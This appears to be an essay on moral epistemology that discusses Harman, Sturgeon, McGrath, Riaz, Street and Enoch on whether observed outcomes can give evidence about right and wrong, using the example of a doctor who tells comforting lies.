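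Harman takes seriously the idea that there are no moral facts, but he doesn't think his argument proves it. We can have evidence for some claims even though they never explain what we observe. For example, claims about the average American don't explain anything we observe about a particular American, but we can support them by studying particular Americans. If facts about wrongness consisted of facts about people in some similar way, facts about people could be evidence of wrongness.

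### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon, a philosopher at Cornell University, argued that moral facts explain many things. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) summarises several of his examples. One is Selim Woodworth, a naval officer who was supposed to lead help to the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada in the winter of 1846–47. Woodworth boasted and delayed while people starved. A historian explained his conduct by concluding that he was simply no good, which seems a reasonable explanation. Sturgeon similarly thinks Hitler's moral depravity helps explain why he ordered the extermination of millions of people.

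Sturgeon supports this with a test. To find out whether a fact is relevant to an explanation, we can ask what would have happened without it. If Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have given those orders, and we would not believe that he was. Our belief therefore seems to depend on the moral fact, just as the physicist's belief depends on the proton.

A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that this reasoning relies on the moral assumption that nobody would order mass extermination and start a world war without being depraved. A critic could object that all our moral assumptions might be wildly mistaken, in which case we might believe Hitler was depraved even if he was not. Sturgeon accepts this but replies that the physicist is in the same position. If her theories were wildly mistaken, she might see the trail and think "proton" when there was no proton.

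His comparison also answers an older argument against moral knowledge, described by Viggiano (2007), that scientific hypotheses have observable consequences while moral principles do not. Scientific hypotheses also need other assumptions before they have observable consequences. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity seemed to predict. The prediction also assumed that they knew about all the large planets, so they kept the theory, gave up the assumption and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they looked for another unknown planet and found nothing. This time the theory was wrong, and Einstein's replaced it.

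A moral principle can also lead to predictions if we add other assumptions. Suppose the doctor believes that comforting lies wrong patients, and assumes that people usually resent being wronged when they find out. She should then expect patients who discover such lies to resent them. If most are instead grateful for the time they spent not knowing, she has to give up either the principle or the assumption about resentment.

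Sturgeon is right that background assumptions don't in themselves make ethics different from science. But some assumptions are easier to check than others. Astronomers who disagreed about gravity could agree on how to use a telescope and on whether it showed a planet. People who disagree about kind lies may also disagree about whether resentment is a sign of having been wronged. The doctor might think that patients resent honest doctors just as much, or that resentment shows only that people dislike finding out they were fooled. The second possibility raises Harman's challenge again, because it explains the resentment without appealing to wrongness.

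In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), Princeton philosopher Sarah McGrath defends a different way for ordinary observations to support moral beliefs. She argues that people can gain moral knowledge in any of the ways they gain other knowledge, including from what others tell them. If the doctor has good reason to think that a certain nurse is a better judge of these matters than she is, then hearing the nurse say "You shouldn't have lied to him" gives her evidence that she shouldn't have. She observes only that the nurse said certain words, which is not a moral fact. The nurse's words could be evidence even if moral facts are nothing like facts about wellbeing or the brain. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, McGrath doesn't deny that people can also know basic moral truths by reflection alone.

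But the nurse's words are evidence only if the doctor has some reason to think the nurse is a good judge. McGrath herself had earlier argued that such reasons are hard to find.

### The missing record

Someone who knows nothing about the weather can still find out whether a forecaster is any good. If the forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain on 100 days and it rained on 79 of them, the forecaster probably knows something. The rain is an independent check because anyone can see whether it is raining without making a forecast.

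McGrath (2008) argued that moral advisers have no comparable record. To count how often the nurse has been right about difficult moral questions, the doctor would have to know the answers. If she could work them out herself, she wouldn't need the nurse, and if she couldn't, she would have no way to check the nurse's record.

*Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, by Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, explains why the usual substitutes for a track record don't help much. People often choose experts by their qualifications, reputation or agreement with other experts. These signs are useful only if people broadly agree about how to measure success, and in ethics even the aims are controversial. People at different times have treated priests, philosophers, shamans and charismatic leaders as moral experts. In a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers from almost 100 countries, a large majority said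 they believed in moral expertise, but they disagreed about what a moral expert is.

One response is to examine how people reach their judgments instead of whether the judgments are correct. Bina and colleagues describe a proposal by Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu, who list six abilities of a reliable moral judge: sound logic, a grasp of moral concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to changing one's mind, empathy and avoidance of bias. The doctor could check whether the nurse has most of these abilities without deciding whether the nurse's views are true. This could rule out some bad advisers. But two advisers might have all six abilities and still disagree about kind lies, as could two people who met all of Railton's criteria.

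The doctor could also test the nurse on easy questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but nearly everyone would pass. McGrath's problem mainly concerns hard cases. Even if the same ability helps with both, passing the test would give the doctor little reason to trust the nurse over anyone else on the hard ones.

If advisers have no record, that may help explain why many people find it odd to hold a moral view just because someone else holds it. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents this oddness as a difficulty for realists, who think there are moral facts that some people might know better than others. Few people would object if a man took a pill just because his doctor recommended it, but many would find it strange if he gave up meat just because his doctor told him that eating it was wrong. *Moral Deference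 and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that deferring to someone no better placed than oneself is suspicious on any subject, an explanation realists could accept. Without a record, the man has little reason to think his doctor knows more than he does about the ethics of meat.

A demand for independent checks can also be too strict. Nobody can test human memory without relying on someone's memory, but people don't conclude that memory is worthless. If the lack of an independent check made other people's moral judgments worthless, it would make one's own worthless too.

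### Riaz's answer

The philosopher Amber Riaz has argued that moral advice does have an independent check, which she calls Feedback. It consists of changes for better or worse in the lives of people who follow the advice. For example, a man in a small village has fallen out with his brother over their late father's land, and an aunt advises him to give his brother half of it. He does so, and over the next year he sleeps better, the brothers start eating together again and their children become friends. Riaz's argument has four steps:

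1. The man follows the advice, and nothing else of importance changes in his life during the same period.
2. His life gets better or worse in certain ways.
3. People who know him combine these changes with details of his situation and their ordinary beliefs about human life, and conclude that the advice was right or wrong.
4. If a high proportion of the aunt's advice turns out to have been right, the best explanation is that she has moral knowledge.

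The first step deals with credit assignment. If the man had also recovered from a long illness that year, his neighbours couldn't tell whether the aunt's advice had made his life better. Riaz is thinking of a fairly traditional, close-knit community, where people know one another well enough to notice such things. She expects moral experts to know the people they advise and doubts that anyone could be an expert on every kind of situation.

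The neighbours do some moral reasoning when they decide that the man's life has improved in ways that matter. Riaz replies that this reasoning is elementary. The neighbours can tell that a reconciliation is better than a feud even if they can't work out what the man should have done about the land, just as someone can taste that a cake is good without knowing how to bake one.

Riaz gives no figures, but suppose people's lives improve after 70% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. The aunt has advised ten people, and eight of their lives have improved. If either all her advice is right or all of it is wrong, each improvement multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each failure to improve multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The full record multiplies the odds by 1.75⁸ × 0.5², or about 22, so the ten lives together are strong evidence even though no single one is.

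### When doing right ruins someone's life

Doing right can also make a person's life worse. An engineer discovers that her company's trains have faulty brakes, and a friend advises her to report it. She does, loses her job, and can't find another in the industry. The passengers who would have died never learn that they were in danger. Observers who judged the advice by what happened to the engineer would conclude that it was terrible.

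Riaz accepts that what is morally right often differs from what is good for the person who does it. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon asks why anyone with a ring that made him invisible would be just, and his question makes sense only because being just can leave a person worse off. This difference is a serious problem for Feedback. Suppose that, among people facing this kind of choice, lives improve after only 20% of right advice but 60% of wrong advice. The record that favoured the aunt by 22 to 1 would then count against her by about 1,640 to 1.

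Observers would sometimes learn more from less obvious changes, such as whether the engineer respects herself or can still face her friends. But another engineer might be right to report the brakes and still be miserable for the rest of her life, while a third might keep quiet, persuade herself that the risk was small and feel content.

Another solution is to count changes in everyone's life, including the passengers'. This would correctly favour reporting the brakes, and it would bring Feedback closer to Railton's standard, which gives equal weight to everyone's interests. But it would require observers to accept that strangers' lives can outweigh an engineer's career. Most people do accept this, but they didn't learn it by observing the engineer's life after she followed the advice. Counting everyone's wellbeing also wouldn't settle the dispute about kind lies, because the doctor and her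 colleague disagree about whether anything besides wellbeing matters.

The closely knit community that makes Feedback possible can also distort it. In a village that shuns anyone who marries outside their caste, a woman who follows advice to reject the man she loves may keep her family and friends, while one who ignores it and marries loses both. The neighbours would see a clear difference between the two lives, but they would have caused most of it themselves. Greene's requirement of a good trainer applies here too, because an adviser can build an excellent record by knowing what the neighbours will punish.

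Riaz's check therefore seems most useful where people already agree about what makes a life go well, where doing right requires little sacrifice and where the community isn't causing the harm. A family quarrel over land may meet all three conditions. If it does, an aunt with a good record deserves more trust than one whose advice usually leads to a new quarrel.

### Street's evolutionary argument

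Even when people agree about what makes a life go well, something other than moral truth may explain their agreement. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection strongly shaped what humans value. For example, nearly everyone thinks that parents should care for their children. Our ancestors who felt this way had more surviving children, and would have had them whether or not parents really have such a duty.

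Different animals might have evolved to make very different judgments. Charles Darwin suggested that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Such people would presumably feel as sure of their duty as we do of ours.

Street argues against realists who think that truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. She asks whether natural selection was related to these truths and argues that either answer is bad for the realist. If there was no relation, selection would have pushed our values in directions unconnected with the truth, and only an enormous coincidence would have brought them close to it. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide where the boat goes.

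The realist could instead say that selection favoured people who could detect the truth about value, just as it favoured people who could see predators. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Caring for children helped our ancestors reproduce because of what it led them to do, and adding that they really ought to have done it does not improve the explanation. McGrath quotes her objection to the idea that people have a "highly specialized, sophisticated capacity" for detecting such truths.

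Street's argument casts doubt on moral feedback as well as moral belief. If natural selection shaped people's judgment of what counts as a good outcome, they can't correct errors in that judgment just by using it to assess more outcomes. The doctor might learn better ways to keep her patients safe, calm and close to their families without ever testing whether these things are good.

The realist David Enoch offers a strong reply. He suggests that survival, or something closely connected with it, is at least somewhat good. If so, when natural selection pushed our ancestors to value things that helped them survive, it also pushed them toward valuing something good. The match between people's values and the truth would then not be a coincidence, even though the truth didn't cause those values. Williamson (2022), in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, supports this kind of reply by arguing that none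 of the main current theories of knowledge requires a causal connection between a person and the facts she knows.

Critics object that Enoch assumes that survival is good, which is one of the things in question. Darwin's bee-like people could likewise argue that killing brothers is good, that natural selection led them to value it, and that their values therefore match the truth. Enoch could answer that every defence of a basic source of belief has to assume something. Nobody can show that human senses are reliable without using them.

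This answer is reasonable, but the senses can also catch one another's mistakes. A straight stick looks bent in water but feels straight. Moral beliefs can conflict in a similar way. Someone who thinks that everyone's suffering matters may notice that he ignores the suffering of foreigners. Evolution would explain his favouritism well, so he has some reason to trust it less. But it might also explain his sympathy, so he can't tell which attitude to give up from where they came from.

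Enoch's reply also doesn't help much with detailed moral questions. If survival and the absence of suffering are good, the doctor is right to care about both, but she can't infer from that whether she may deceive a patient to reduce his suffering.

### Suffering as evidence

Suffering might be an exception to Harman's argument, because whoever suffers seems to be in direct contact with something bad. The burning cat feels the pain itself, unlike the observer who judges what someone else is doing, and it can find the pain awful without any moral upbringing. If pain hurts partly because the sufferer experiences it as bad, then its badness might help explain why people judge it to be bad.

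Suppose the doctor develops cancer. Her oncologist tells her that the next treatment may cure her, but she later learns from her notes that it never could have. She feels foolish and alone, and furious about the month she spent in hospital. She already knew that some patients react this way, but she didn't know what it was like. In *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, Chappell (2024) criticises philosophers for a kind of envy of science when they discuss evidence in ethics, and argues that their methods have excluded other forms of evidence. The doctor's month in hospital could plausibly be such evidence, since it might lead her to notice things about being deceived that she would never have thought to put in a questionnaire.

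The philosopher Eric Wiland suggests that people gain moral expertise by experiencing different kinds of pleasure and suffering, because they can then judge which matter more. He builds on Mill, who thought the best judges of two pleasures were people who had experienced both. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, thinks this stretches the idea of moral experience too far. Breaking a toe, visiting the dentist and losing a loved one are all painful, but they aren't all lessons in morality. Just as knowing the price of timber is useful to an architect, knowing how bad various pains are is useful for moral judgment, but it doesn't make a person good at it.

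McGrath prefers to use the term only for experiences that present morally significant features in a privileged way, and thinks that perception combined with emotion may do this. Someone may not object to a kind of joke until she sees the face of the person it is about. McGrath argues that witnessing a particular event can teach people that something they thought harmless is wrong, and that philosophers tend to overlook such knowledge because they mostly discuss general types of case. But the emotion may also mislead. A doctor who tells a patient the truth and sees his face fall could become just as convinced that honesty is cruel.

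### From "bad for me" to "wrong to inflict"

If the doctor learns from her own illness that being deceived is bad for her, she is still some way from learning that it is wrong to deceive her patients. She would also have to accept three further claims:

1. Being deceived is bad for her patients too.
2. Because it is bad for them, she has a reason not to do it, even when it costs her nothing.
3. This reason is strong enough to make deceiving them wrong.

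She can investigate the first claim by listening to patients, though some may mind much less than she did. The second is a moral claim because it requires her to care about how things go for someone else. Knowing about other people's pain doesn't guarantee that she will care, since a torturer may be better at his job the better he understands his victim's suffering. The third claim depends on what else matters. Surgeons cause pain without wronging anyone, and a patient who never discovers a lie may have been wronged without suffering.

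In a post on an effective altruism forum, one writer tries to close this gap by claiming that for any conscious agent, there is some knowledge that would make it act morally. The author argues that correct beliefs are usually useful, so an agent that can feel good and bad has a reason to learn to think well. It will eventually learn what extreme suffering is like and that other beings can suffer too. The author asks readers to imagine a button that would prevent a great deal of suffering in their own future, and a second that would prevent the same suffering for a stranger. In this scenario, people who don't press the second button won't feel guilty or even sorry for the stranger. The author expects most people to press both, and concludes that suffering seems important to a rational agent regardless of who suffers.

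The author also argues that a rational agent shouldn't act on the idea that nothing matters. If nothing matters, the agent loses nothing by helping the stranger, but if suffering matters, helping prevents something terrible. So even a small chance that suffering matters would be enough reason to help.

The button example shows that many people care about strangers' suffering, but its readers are humans who already have moral beliefs. Someone who pressed only the first button might know everything about the stranger's pain and not care. The author could say that this person still lacked some knowledge, but could say the same about anyone who behaved badly, so it is hard to see what would count against the claim. The argument about small chances shows at most how an agent should act when it is uncertain, not that suffering matters. It also does not work against an egoist, who thinks that only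 his own suffering matters to him and so already has a theory on which some things are worth doing.

The author suggests that the claim might one day be testable. If someone built a conscious AI with no moral instructions and it started to act morally after learning enough about the world, that would support it. But observers would first have to decide what counted as acting morally. The author's definition requires an agent to favour good experiences over bad ones and to be relatively impartial about whose they are. An AI that met this definition might lie to patients whenever a lie made them happier, and the doctor's colleague would say it had failed the test.

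### How the verdict depends on what moral truth is

How much the doctor can learn about right and wrong from the hospital's findings depends on what would make a moral claim true. Realists disagree about this. Naturalist realists think that moral facts are part of the natural world, so an outcome can be evidence of wrongness much as a fever is evidence of infection. If acting wrongly consists in giving too little weight to someone's interests, as Railton's theory implies, then finding that lies badly damage patients' interests is evidence that the lies are wrong. The doctor still needs a reason to accept this account of wrongness over her colleague's. No single outcome will establish it, but a naturalist could argue that it best explains a wide range of moral judgments and social changes, as Sturgeon thought that the injustice of slavery helped explain opposition to slavery.

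Non-naturalist realists think moral facts are of a different kind. Enoch, as McGrath quotes him, describes them as "abstract, outside of space-time, causally inert". Wrongness of this sort can't make a patient angry or a widow cry. Outcomes can still refute the factual premise in the doctor's argument, and a trustworthy person's testimony could still support a moral belief. But people would have to know the basic principles in some other way, probably by reflection. Scarfone (2018), in *The Trouble About Moral Facts*, suggests that if nobody can defend this view, moral facts might exist without anyone being able to know them. The doctor could then be acting wrongly and have no way to find out.

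Constructivism gives outcomes a more direct role. If moral truth depends on what informed and impartial people would accept, the doctor can learn about it by finding out how patients respond once they are informed. If nearly all of them, including those who felt better for the lie, rejected a rule that allowed doctors to deceive them, this would be evidence against her principle as well as her factual premise. Street is a constructivist, and her evolutionary argument doesn't threaten her own view, because she thinks truths about value depend on what people already value. A drawback of her version is that a perfectly consistent person who valued only cruelty would be making no mistake, so no outcome could show him that he was.

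Expressivists don't expect moral judgments to explain observations, because they think these judgments serve to express attitudes. Harman compares expecting such an explanation to expecting one from someone who cries "Alas!" or tells another person to close the door. Outcomes can still change the doctor's attitudes. If she already disapproves of leaving people worse off, the hospital's findings give her a reason to disapprove of her lies. An expressivist can sincerely call this change an improvement, and in doing so expresses approval of the doctor's new attitude. A colleague who admires merciful liars could just as sincerely call it a loss.
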